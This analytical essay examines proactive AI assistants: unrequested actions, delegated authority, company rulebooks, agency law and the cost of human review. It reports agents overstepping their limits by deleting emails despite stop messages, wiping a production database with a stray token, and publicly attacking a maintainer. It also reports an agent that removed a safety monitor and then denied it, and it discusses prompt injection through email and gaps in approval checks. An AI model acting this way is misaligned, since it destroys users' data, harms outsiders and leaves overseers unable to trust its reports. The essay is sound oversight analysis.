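OpenAI's revenue looks like a stronger reason for doubt. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (Fortune, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Dots were on sale for almost exactly those two months and evidently didn't produce a jump in revenue.

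A visible rise in OpenAI's revenue would have required many new subscribers. One per cent of $50 billion is $500 million a year, or about 417,000 new customers on the $100-a-month plan. Dots could have attracted 200,000, a good result for a new feature on an expensive plan, without visibly changing the total. The flat figure suggests that proactive assistants had not yet transformed OpenAI's business, but it is weak evidence of whether customers like them. The expansion to Plus came after the period ended, and since existing Plus subscribers pay nothing extra, most of its effect would appear as fewer cancellations.

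### Competition and the fear of losing trust

A provider that wasted its customers' attention or steered their purchases would risk losing them to a rival, and by late 2026 several rivals offered similar products. Customers could also pressure a provider into changing its plans. OpenAI had planned to cut usage limits on its $200 plan, but after a backlash it doubled the limits on all three Pro plans on 30 October (McNeal, 2026, *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits*) and kept its extended limits for dots.

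A company also has more to lose with an assistant that can access someone's email and money than with a chatbot. In the experiments described earlier, people's trust fell further after one overstep than it rose again afterwards. The companies' rules are consistent with a fear of losing that trust. Anthropic gives up whatever it might earn from share trading by Duet, and Meta lets users make Muse less proactive, although fewer suggestions presumably mean fewer commissions.

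This restraint works best on things customers can see. Everyone on the $200 plan could see that the limit was about to fall and could complain together. But a user sees nothing unusual when her assistant skips a worthwhile check or sends her to the more expensive of two shops, and she may even be grateful if the coffee machine she bought works.

In the shop example, the provider earns an extra $6.80 each time it steers a purchase. If a customer who finds out leaves, costing the provider $200 in future profit, steering loses money once customers detect more than 3.4% of cases. If memory and habit keep half of these customers from leaving, that threshold doubles to 6.8%. A journalist or regulator who exposed the practice to everyone at once could make steering ruinous even at a much lower detection rate.

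Competition can also make the problem worse. Customers can easily compare subscription prices, and Muse's subscription is free. A company that lowers its price to match has to recover the money from commission, advertising or data, whose cost to customers is harder to see.

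## Whose authority an unrequested action rests on

A user who approves a $110 coffee machine has at least agreed to that purchase, even if her assistant steered her towards it. Agents do much unrequested work without such approval. When someone makes a request, a reviewer can check whether the agent fulfilled it. Without a request, the reviewer can compare the action only with a goal the agent inferred or a standing instruction the user gave before she knew what would come up.

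Neither an inferred goal nor a standing instruction is a good substitute for an explicit request. An inferred goal may exist only in the agent's reasoning. A standing instruction is at least in the user's own words, but "keep the vendor contracts in order" doesn't specify whether the agent may end one.

### Three ways to get the printers wrong

An agent may misread what the user needs, or read it correctly but have no permission to act. It may also rely on a permission that the user gave for another purpose or that has lapsed. An agent handling the office manager's printer contract could make any of these mistakes.

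Suppose she has told her assistant to keep her calendar in line with the firm's contracts. It reads the vendor's email and moves her reminder to late March. But the contract doesn't let the vendor change the date by email, so the printer contract still renews on 1 June. The assistant had permission to edit the calendar, but it based this edit on a false belief about the renewal date.

Suppose the contract does allow the change, and the manager dislikes the printers. She has until 1 April to give notice, and overnight the assistant sends the vendor a notice of termination. It has the date right and may well be right that she wants to end the contract, but she has only ever let it read contracts and edit her calendar. Pei and colleagues make the same distinction using the example of a trip in someone's diary. Finding that the traveller lacks supplies can justify a reminder, but the agent needs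 separate evidence that it may buy them.

A permission can lapse when circumstances change. Suppose the manager told the assistant in November to cancel any equipment lease due for renewal before the firm moved offices in May. The firm called off the move in February, but nobody told the assistant. In March it cancels the printer lease, and it can quote her instruction word for word. Even a recent permission can be used for something other than its purpose. If she gave the assistant a login to the vendor's website to download invoices, it could use the same login to accept the new renewal date.

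Reading the contract would prevent the wrong reminder, and a list of permitted actions would prevent the unauthorised notice. To prevent the lease's cancellation, the assistant would need a record of why the manager gave the instruction and a way to learn that the reason no longer applied. A more capable model will probably misread fewer contracts, but it would still need permission to send the notice.

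Existing tests don't separate these mistakes well. In the HALO benchmark described earlier, annotators could mark a response "Excessive" either because it went beyond what the evidence supported or because it exceeded the agent's authority, so the benchmark's "Excessive" rates don't show how often models acted without permission.

An agent also needs to be right on every point at once. If the assistant is 95% sure of each of three points (that it has understood the need, that the manager allows this kind of action, and that the permission still applies), the chance that all three hold is about 86% (0.95³), assuming they are independent. That would be too low for the unrequested toner order. Even if the assistant were certain that the manager would agree, it would be acting on a prediction rather than on her agreement.

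### The case for implied authority

People rarely give a good human assistant a complete list of permitted actions. The assistant moves a meeting that clashes with a flight or chases a late invoice without asking, and an employer who had to approve each step would get little benefit from having an assistant. On this view, a person who delegates a job also authorizes the ordinary steps needed to do it.

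OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, accepts part of this argument. It says that confirming every step is impractical and warns that too many trivial questions could teach people to approve everything automatically. An assistant that always asks may therefore be supervised less effectively than one that asks only about important matters.

Waiting can also be expensive. Suppose the printers cost £400 a month, the contract renews for a year, and nobody can reach the manager until after 1 April. If there is an 80% chance that she wants to end the contract, waiting costs the firm £3,840 on average (0.8 × £4,800). If wrongly ending it would cost £2,000 to put right, sending the notice costs £400 on average (0.2 × £2,000).

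That calculation depends on nobody being available, which is unusual. The manager will be at her desk seven hours after the vendor's email arrives, with two weeks to spare, so asking her has almost no downside. Even if she were away, the assistant could write to a colleague who has authority over the contract. The argument from delay is strong only when the deadline comes before anyone suitable can answer, and stronger still when the firm can undo the action afterwards. It also leaves out any rule the firm has about who may end a contract, and a junior employee who signed in a director's name would be in trouble even if doing so saved £3,840.

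The comparison with human assistants is weak for a similar reason, because a new agent has no record to justify the freedom given to a trusted secretary. A secretary usually gains that freedom over months, as her employer sees which decisions she gets right, and she can lose it again. Oh and colleagues recommend that agents track explicit delegation, which they can observe, separately from confidence and other states that they have to infer, and update both as evidence arrives. If a developer who used to let an agent edit test code starts reviewing those edits after several errors, the agent should treat the reviews as a sign that it has less freedom than before.

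A model's mistakes also affect more people than a secretary's. If an assistant has ten million users and wrongly contacts a vendor for one in 10,000 of them each week, it sends 1,000 unwanted messages weekly.

### The case against

An agent relying on implied authority has to infer both what the user wants and that she would let it act. The same misreading may produce both conclusions. If an office manager grumbles about paper jams and the agent takes this as a decision to change supplier, it will also conclude that she would be glad for it to end the contract. Its confidence that it has permission is then no safeguard, because that confidence comes from its mistake about what she wants.

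Human employees also have to infer what their employers would allow, so this objection can't rule out every inference. But it is a reason to require some evidence of permission that the agent did not produce itself, such as the manager's written instruction or her approval of the same action last month. The agent's own note that she "prefers to cancel underused equipment" would not be enough, particularly if a background run has rewritten it several times.

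Unrequested actions may also affect people who never agreed to them. The vendor may reassign a technician after receiving the termination notice, and the manager's colleagues may arrive to find no printers. Requested actions affect outsiders too, but then a person has decided to affect them and can answer for that decision. When an agent acts on a guess, perhaps nobody has considered the vendor's interests.

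This second objection has little force against preparation. A private note about the contract barely affects the vendor, although the assistant may have to read other people's emails to write it. The arguments support letting an agent prepare material fairly freely and make small, easily reversible internal changes, while requiring clear permission before it messages outsiders, spends money or makes new commitments. An emergency might justify an exception, but a user who wants one can say so in advance.

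### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI added rules for agents to the Model Spec in September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an agent may act only with the user's "explicit or implicit agreement" on permitted actions, subgoals and costs. The October 2025 edition required the user and agent to agree on which subgoals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must stop and ask. If an action outside this scope seemed to be in the user's interest, the agent had to report the opportunity and get approval before acting.

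In one of that edition's examples, a user is having trouble with a colleague. The model may suggest ways to approach the colleague but must never send a message on its own to resolve the problem. The unrequested termination notice would break this rule, however good the assistant's reasons were.

OpenAI also required every scope to have a "shutdown timer", after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope. This deals with lapsed permissions, but it is awkward for a standing monitor. With a one-day timer, the manager would have to confirm a new scope about thirty times a month, and she would soon stop reading the requests. A one-year timer would have left the November instruction in force when the assistant cancelled the printers in March.

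The words "implicit agreement" leave a larger gap. OpenAI allows a product's design to set the scope, as when a developer switches on automatic changes in a coding tool. By the same reasoning, someone who switches on a proactive assistant may have agreed to whatever that assistant normally does, including things she has not thought about. In the large organisations that received dots by default, the agreement rested partly on an administrator not having objected.

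The vendor's email cannot widen the scope. The October 2025 edition ranks instructions by authority, with OpenAI's fixed rules at the top. Text that a tool retrieves has no authority unless a higher instruction delegates some to it, but OpenAI lets models give relevant tool output implicit authority where this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. The assistant may therefore use the email as evidence of a new date, but a line in it asking customers to "confirm acceptance today" does not permit the assistant to accept.

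OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. This describes unrequested work fairly well, and taken alone it could give an agent a lot of freedom.

Other parts of the new text limit that freedom. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes an instruction that the model should help users reflect on what they want, but not treat a decision it predicts they will make as one they have "already made". He also notes a new rule against getting round a restriction by delegating the work or acting indirectly, so an assistant that may not write to the vendor may not have another agent do it.

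*OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news report, compares the new Model Spec with the August edition. The model must now keep what users have said separate from what it has inferred about them. It also needs explicit and specific permission for side effects that place a large burden on the user beyond what her request naturally implies, or that harm other people beyond what social norms allow. A standing instruction like "Keep the vendor contracts in order" is probably not specific enough to permit a termination. However, the rule judges the burden on the user against what her request implies, and an unrequested action has no request. The model would have to use the standing instruction instead, and a vague instruction would limit it less than a specific one.

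In OpenAI's example of an old instruction meeting a new situation, a user who once asked the model to stop her ordering sweets on impulse now asks for a lava cake. OpenAI counts both placing the order as if she had never given the earlier instruction and refusing outright as violations. The model should ask whether she means to make an exception or would like to wait before deciding. An assistant that found the November instruction about leases could likewise ask whether it still applies. But the cake user is present, and her request plainly conflicts with her old instruction. The office manager is asleep, and the assistant has to suspect a conflict that nobody has mentioned.

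Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. He also regrets that OpenAI moved its rule on limiting side effects from the highest level, which nobody can override, to one that users can override. He cites Claude Opus's assessment that the move changes nothing in practice, given what users could already permit.

### What Anthropic tells its models

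Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on judgment. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. Anthropic asks Claude to act like a conscientious professional and stay within what people have asked and authorised it to do. If Claude is fixing one bug and notices others, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. By that standard, the agent in Oh and colleagues' parsing example should normally have mentioned the second defect before repairing it.

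Anthropic also tells Claude to avoid high-stakes actions that the people it works for have prohibited or would prohibit if asked. This rules out some harmful actions that no one thought to forbid. But Claude has to predict what they would prohibit, and an agent that has misread the manager will predict her answer wrongly too. OpenAI's 2025 rule is safer in that case because an agent's prediction that she would approve doesn't widen its scope. However, the agent has to ask more questions, and it misses more chances to help when nobody answers.

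Anthropic recognises that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long autonomous tasks. It suggests that Claude find a way to ask someone, make its choices clear and reversible, and carry on with other work in the meantime. Claude should be especially careful just before a destructive action, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay. If another agent without the authority to approve an action passes on an approval, Claude should treat it as a report that someone gave approval. If Claude notices a process still running that no human seems to be aware of, it may bring the work to an orderly close or seek human attention before continuing. This last provision comes closest to addressing the problem of a forgotten monitor, but it depends on Claude noticing that the monitor has been forgotten.

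These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, so a user can't treat a published rule as a guarantee that her assistant will follow it.

### Agents with nothing to do

When nobody has asked an agent to do anything, its training may influence what it does more than its user's wishes do. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, tested this by running six models from 2025 three times each. He told each agent in its prompt that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. Each run lasted ten cycles, and the agent's final response in one cycle became a private note to itself for the next. The agent could save and search memories and send messages to a human operator, who replied briefly but did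 not start conversations.

Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In seven, the agent invented a project and carried it out over several cycles. In four, it ran experiments on its own behaviour. In the remaining seven, it developed philosophical ideas about its own nature. The pattern depended heavily on the model. All six runs with GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, all three with Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy, and Grok 4 produced each pattern once.

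One o3 agent spent several cycles on work that nobody had requested or was waiting for. It decided to build a knowledge base and chose to study ant colonies. By the fifth cycle it had designed a search algorithm in which simulated ants leave a repellent signal on bad routes. It then analysed the algorithm mathematically, wrote a program to test it and looked for bugs, although it could not run the code.

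Another agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, tried to predict its own first action in the next cycle. It predicted that it would message the operator, but it read its stored description of itself instead. It then changed the experiment to predict only the general type of action. An operator would have had trouble predicting that agent's behaviour from its stated plans.

The models that turned free time into projects did not consult the operator much. The o3 agents sent an average of 0.7 messages per run and GPT-5 sent 2.3, compared with 7.7 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 8.3 for Claude Sonnet 4. This is a weak pattern, with only six models, and Grok 4 also sent few messages, at 2.0 per run. But it fits the worry that an idle agent in an office, if it has a strong habit of producing things, may find work to do and tell nobody.

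In 18 runs, no agent asked for more capabilities, complained about its tools or tried to continue beyond the end of its session, which is mildly reassuring. But if the runs were independent, the true rate of such behavior could still be as high as about 15%, at 95% confidence. The agents also had little opportunity to do harm, because they had no email account, no money and no files belonging to other people.

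The runs also included some instructions. The prompt described the agent as designed for "continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore, so the agents' exploration is unsurprising. The operator's replies also influenced them. When Claude Opus 4.1 asked one operator about the "win condition" of their exchange, the operator mentioned being mortal, and the agent spent its remaining effort on the meaning of finite games. Szeider attributes the patterns to training and does not claim that the models are conscious. Newer models have since replaced all six, and the experiment needs repeating with current models, realistic tools and more than ten cycles.

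### Harmful actions in 2026

Deployed agents have had those tools, and some have done damage. In February, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, asked her OpenClaw agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she approved. It started deleting emails anyway and ignored the messages she sent from her phone telling it to stop, so she had to run to the computer hosting it. By her account, the inbox was so large that the software condensed the agent's context and lost her instruction to wait. She had used the same arrangement on a smaller test inbox without trouble.

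The same month, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the submission under a policy that requires a human to take part in AI-assisted contributions. The agent then looked into his background and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. Its anonymous operator later said they had set it up to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. They denied telling it to attack Shambaugh or reading the post before it appeared. The operator had an obvious reason to play down their part, and outsiders cannot check the whole account. If it is accurate, the agent used a general permission to blog to attack a stranger who had agreed to none of this.

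In April, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. According to the company's founder, Jer Crane, the agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when a login problem blocked it. To fix the problem, it deleted a storage volume using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The company had created the token to manage web addresses, but the hosting provider's system also accepted it for deletions. The deletion erased the database and its backups within seconds.

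The agent was asked to do the job, but not to delete anything. Crane's company had intended the token for one purpose, but the software did not restrict it to that purpose. The same thing would happen if the office manager's assistant used its invoice login to accept a new contract. A reviewer who treats technical permission, which shows what an agent can do, as proof of what it is authorized to do will approve both the deletion and the contract.

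These accounts come from the people involved and became known because something went badly wrong, so they can't show how common such actions are. Constantin reports that in October OpenAI also said one of its own agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. An outsider can't tell whether the agent misunderstood its scope or ignored it without knowing what it had permission to change. The denial is worrying either way, because a reviewer with no request to compare an action against may be tempted to rely on the agent's explanation.

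### What the law asks about authority

Lawyers have long had to decide when one person's unrequested act binds another. In American law, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of court-made rules published in 2006, bases *actual authority* on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, given what the principal has communicated. The belief must be reasonable when the agent acts, so an old instruction isn't enough if the agent has since learned that the reason for it no longer exists. *Implied authority* is the part of actual authority that covers steps necessary or incidental to an authorised job. An employee told to keep the printers running can probably order toner, but it would be hard to argue that the job includes ending the lease.

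*Apparent authority* protects the vendor. If the manager's firm has led the vendor to believe that someone may speak for it, the firm can be bound even if it had privately forbidden that person to act. A firm that lets an assistant negotiate with vendors from an official address for months may have difficulty disowning the assistant's next message. A principal can also *ratify* an unauthorised act by accepting it afterwards, which is useful when the assistant has correctly guessed what the principal wanted.

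These rules don't transfer directly to software. The *Restatement* treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as legal agents. A court might therefore ask whether the firm put the system into use and whether the vendor was entitled to rely on the result, rather than what the assistant reasonably believed. The firm might then have less protection from its assistant's mistakes than from an employee's.

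Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every US state has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did, so lack of human review is not a defence by itself. The federal E-SIGN Act adds that the agent's action must be legally attributable to the person it would bind, which raises the question of whether the agent had authority. A United Nations model law on automated contracting, completed in 2024, offers countries an optional rule that would prevent the other party from relying on an automated action if the person behind it could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected. Such a rule might stop a vendor from relying on a termination notice that arrived at three in the morning, a day after the customer's manager had praised the printers.

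The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes and not use it in ways incompatible with them. To judge compatibility, organisations consider the link between the old and new purposes, the context in which they collected the data, its sensitivity, the possible consequences and any safeguards. If a firm's assistant reads staff emails to find contract deadlines, the firm would find it very hard to justify reusing those emails to work out who might resign. "Find ways to help" is a poor description of a purpose, because almost any use could fit it. The regulation largely exempts a private person organising her own household, but it still applies to the company that provides her assistant.

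The EU's AI Act deals with supervision more directly, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them, but it doesn't generally require a person to approve each action in advance. An assistant that reads contracts and moves reminders would not normally qualify as high-risk, though one that began ranking job applicants from the same inbox might. The requirements were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

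## Reviewing work that nobody asked for

A limit on an agent's authority does little good unless somebody notices when the agent exceeds it. When an assistant works overnight, that person is usually the user, who sees only the results the next morning.

### What the reviewer lacks

When the office manager asks for a summary of the printer contract, she knows what she wanted and will notice if she gets the photocopier contract instead. But if the assistant moves her reminder from late April to late March without being asked, she has to work out why before she can judge whether the change was right. To do that, she has to open the vendor's email and the contract, which is most of the work she hoped to avoid.

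She also wasn't there to watch the agent work. Developers who work alongside a coding agent often catch mistakes as they happen. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, and 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary. One interviewee found it hard to understand what an agent had done from the final result alone. After an overnight run, the manager has only the final result and perhaps a log.

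By the time she finds a mistake, other work may depend on it. Suppose the assistant wrongly notes on Monday that the printer contract renews on 1 May. On Tuesday it moves the reminder, on Wednesday it changes the budget forecast, and on Thursday it drafts a request for quotes from other suppliers. If she corrects Monday's note on Friday, she still has to find and fix the reminder, the forecast and the request.

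An agent's omissions are the hardest part of its work to review. If it reads 100 emails and reports three, the user can judge those three, but she won't see a missed deadline among the other 97. A full log would list them all, but checking it properly could take as long as reading the inbox. Because she sees the agent's false alarms but not its omissions, adjusting it according to her complaints will probably make it report less and miss more.

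### Forty items a day

Suppose the assistant produces 40 unrequested items a day, counting notes, suggestions and changes, and the manager spends 30 seconds on each. Review takes 20 minutes, so the work helps only if it saves her more than 20 minutes a day. If only one item in ten is useful, each useful one has to save more than five minutes. If they save less than that, doubling the output to 80 items of the same quality doubles her net loss of time.

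She could review only the consequential items, such as payments and messages to outsiders. If there are four a day, reviewing them takes two minutes. That proportion is realistic for some kinds of work. Kai Zhou, a software engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, built a tool that automatically approved an agent's routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent the sensitive ones to a person.

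The manager's other 36 items go through unread. If 5% of them are wrong, that is 1.8 mistakes a day, or nine in a working week. If each takes ten minutes longer to fix because nobody caught it at once, the mistakes cost her 18 minutes a day, exactly the time she saved by not reading. In general, reviewing an item is worthwhile when

q · d · h > r

where q is the probability that the item is wrong, d is the probability that the reviewer notices, h is the time saved by catching the mistake now, and r is the time the review takes. In this example q is 0.05, h is ten minutes and r is half a minute, so review breaks even only if she notices every mistake.

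### How carefully people read approval requests

People often miss dangerous requests when they review an agent's work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on code in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. They refused the command 13.6% of the time overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

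If a review catches 13.6% of mistakes (d), spending half a minute checking an item with a 5% chance of being wrong is worthwhile only if catching the mistake saves at least 74 minutes or so. That may be true of a payment or a deletion, but not of most calendar entries.

Anthropic gave the same commands to an automatic check, in which a second model reviews each action. The check blocked 89% of them. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so using both would have raised the total to 89.6%. Anthropic doesn't say how many safe commands the check would have blocked by mistake in this experiment, which matters because a check that blocked everything would score 100%. The testers had none of their own work at risk, and people who do may read more carefully. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to favour the automatic check, since it lets the company's agents run for longer without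 stopping.

Its data from real projects also favor the automatic check, though less strongly. Among sessions from May and June that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so the groups may have been doing different work.

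*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 adults who, like the office manager, don't work in software. Each supervised a simulated day in which an agent attempted 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the day's tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading recent bank transactions. In the first group, each action needed the person's approval. In the second, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the person. People in the third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, for sending or publishing, for deleting, and for reading private information.

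| Method | Approval requests | Total time | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 142 s | 59.6% |
| Model refers some actions | 10.0 | 120 s | 53.9% |
| Own standing rules | 10.9 | 129 s | 39.6% |

The people who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection, mainly because 81% of the rules they chose were "ask". When the agent asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. The experiment can't show why they approved more than the other groups did.

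Some of these approvals may have been sensible. In the group that reviewed every action, 88% accepted an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, the group still accepted about a third of the unrequested actions. People with standing rules approved 24 of the 56 requests for actions they had earlier said the agent should never take.

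Approving all 18 actions took about eight seconds per action. At that speed, the office manager would get through her 40 items in just over five minutes instead of 20. If she read as Yan's participants did, she would also approve about 40% of the actions that went beyond her instructions.

### What changes with experience

In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% of respondents said they read approval requests carefully and 33.6% said they skim them. A third said they had become less careful over time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention *approval fatigue*.

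Many people turn off some or all approval requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with approvals disabled. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent approve everything automatically. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files, so reading it carefully might not have helped. A few reports involved both problems.

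Software makers have given users little choice about how an agent's actions are approved. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared five commercial agents with 21 proposed permission systems. Users often had to choose between frequent permission requests and an automatic reviewer they could barely control, if at all.

Experienced users seem to replace some approvals with interruptions. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic found in a study of Claude Code that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. *measuring agent autonomy anthropic*, a summary of the same study, puts the figure above 40% for people with at least 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had stopped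 checking every step and instead intervened when something looked wrong. That is a reasonable way to supervise an agent while working nearby, but it can't work while the user is asleep.

Evidence about activity logs is weaker. Two-thirds of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they check an agent's logs or reasoning, and 52.3% said they check its results once it has finished. None of these studies tested whether users would find a mistake planted in a log. In Oh and colleagues' trust study, the participants who accepted overnight work that needed correction knew that it did, whereas a real user has to discover that first.

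Reviewers' time may be better spent on plans than on individual actions. Claude Code users approve 97% of individual requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting a larger job. Plans may just need changing more often than commands do. Still, unlike 40 separate approvals, a proposal for how the assistant will handle vendor contracts this month gives the manager something she can compare with her own intentions.

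### What the usual safeguards catch and miss

*Read-only access*, which dots use for their background research, limits the harm an agent can do when it misunderstands something. Of Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 98.1% were more comfortable granting it than other permissions, but 58.9% would never give an agent access to their email or other personal information, without which a proactive assistant can't find much. Read-only access doesn't protect privacy, and Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* points out that the data may belong to the user's family or employer. The assistant can also still misread something and give the manager a wrong date, which she may act on herself.

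*Approval by type of action* stops the agent before it takes any action on a set list, such as spending money or sending a message. Ortiz reports that Wallet, a ChatGPT feature that OpenAI opened to American Plus subscribers in December, requires the user to approve purchases. Such a rule helps only if the user reads the request, and it misses serious mistakes in categories that look harmless, such as editing reminders. For example, if the assistant moves a reminder past the deadline for giving notice on the firm's printer contract, the firm could have to pay £400 a month for another year.

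The software also has to recognise which type an action belongs to. Yan had a language model sort 120 tools by their likely consequences, then simulated rules forbidding each type. The rules missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced missed tools to 11% but raised wrongly blocked ones to 7%. Yan deliberately included ambiguous tools, so the error rate may be lower in ordinary use.

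*Spending limits* work even when nobody is paying attention. If the manager caps toner orders at £100 a month, she can't lose more than that on them. A limit of £20 per order wouldn't cap the total, because the assistant could place ten orders. Spending limits also don't stop actions that cost nothing at the time, such as sending an email that ends a lease. *Time limits* stop an agent that is stuck repeating itself, but the PocketOS agent needed only seconds to delete a database. Claude Code's automatic mode instead goes back to asking a person after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session. If that happened at night, the work would stop until somebody woke up, which is usually fine for office tasks.

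*Expiring permissions* involve the same compromise as OpenAI's shutdown timer. If the limit is too short, people must constantly renew permissions, and if it is too long, permissions stay in force after the reason for them has gone. With a 90-day limit, the manager's November instruction to cancel leases would have expired before March, but keeping ten such permissions active would take about 40 renewals a year.

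Slow review is much safer when the user can undo the agent's actions. Salerno and colleagues' interviewees mention relying on backups and on Git, which keeps earlier versions of code. The manager can restore a calendar entry a week later, but she can't unsend a message or take back a password that a stranger has seen. Reversing an action also doesn't reverse whatever came after it, as with the budget forecast and the request for quotes. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. For overnight work, the countdown would have to start when the user is next at her desk, because she would sleep through a ten-minute delay at 2 a.m.

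*Daily summaries* can reveal patterns that single approvals hide, such as six small orders from the same shop. A forty-line summary takes only two minutes to read, at three seconds a line. However, if the assistant writes the summary itself, it will report any false belief about the contract as fact and omit anything it overlooked. Ordinary software can list the actions more reliably, but it can't judge whether they were wise.

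The manager could combine the summary with a few thorough checks. If the software picks five of the 40 items at random each day and she examines them properly, she has about an 85% chance of catching a mistake within 14 days if it recurs daily, but only a one in eight chance if it happens once. Under this arrangement, she could estimate how much the assistant misses only by also checking some of the emails it chose to ignore.

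### Messages from strangers

Outsiders cause some of the assistant's mistakes on purpose. Anyone who knows the manager's address can send an email that her assistant will read. A language model receives its user's instructions and the emails it reads in the same context, and it may treat a sentence in an email as an instruction. Security researchers call an attempt to exploit this *prompt injection*.

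Background reading increases the exposure. When the manager asks about one email, she chooses what the assistant reads. An overnight run goes through everything that has arrived, including mail from strangers, and nobody is there to notice if the assistant behaves oddly. A vague standing instruction adds to the risk because so many actions could plausibly fall under it. *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) quotes OpenAI's chief information security officer making this point about the company's Atlas browser. He considered adding ingredients to a shopping cart generally safer than a broad request to review someone's emails and take whatever action the emails require.

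Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to measure how often such attacks succeed. The company tried 72 scenarios ten times each on coding agents available in July 2026. With GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attempts succeeded when the agent had full access and 5.83% when OpenAI's automatic reviewer was on. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models with Anthropic's automatic check.

The attacks came from work against an older Claude model, and the test left out safeguards built into the companies' own browser tools, so the rates for complete products may differ. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer. Even when none of the 720 attempts succeeded, the true rate could, at 95% confidence, be as high as about 0.4% if the attempts were independent, or about 4% if the ten repetitions of each scenario amount to a single trial.

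A low attack success rate matters more for an agent that reads continuously. If one hostile message arrived each week, each with a 5.83% chance of success, the chance of at least one success within a year would be about 96%. Most junk mail is much cruder, and most people won't receive one of these attacks a week, but the user can't control how many arrive.

Willison worries more about hidden instructions than about accidental damage, and notes that Anthropic's automatic check let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with testers. The ordinary safeguards can limit the harm. For example, an agent that can read mail but cannot send anything out or spend money is much less useful to an attacker. Asking the assistant what happened is a poor safeguard, because a message that changes its actions may also change its summary of them. A false entry in its memory could then affect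 later runs.

### Who pays for review

The user does most of the reviewing, and her time doesn't appear in the provider's accounts. At $30 an hour, 20 minutes of review a day comes to $200 over 20 working days, ten times the price of a $20 subscription. An approval request therefore costs the provider very little to add as a safeguard, and if something goes wrong, the provider can point out that she approved it.

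Safeguards that reduce customers' work cost the provider money. Suppose a clearer log and a second automatic check cost $1 a month per customer and save each customer ten minutes, worth $5. If they make each customer one percentage point more likely to renew, and a renewal is worth $60 in future profit, the provider earns back only 60 cents. It loses 40 cents even though the customer gains $5. Mistakes that customers never discover don't affect renewals, so the provider gains least from preventing the mistakes that are hardest to notice.

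Competition would help if customers could tell good review from bad, but in Yan's experiment they couldn't. People felt highly in control under all three methods, with no reliable difference between the rules group and the others, even though the share of unrequested actions blocked ranged from about 40% to 60%. A provider could therefore weaken its protection considerably without its customers feeling less safe.

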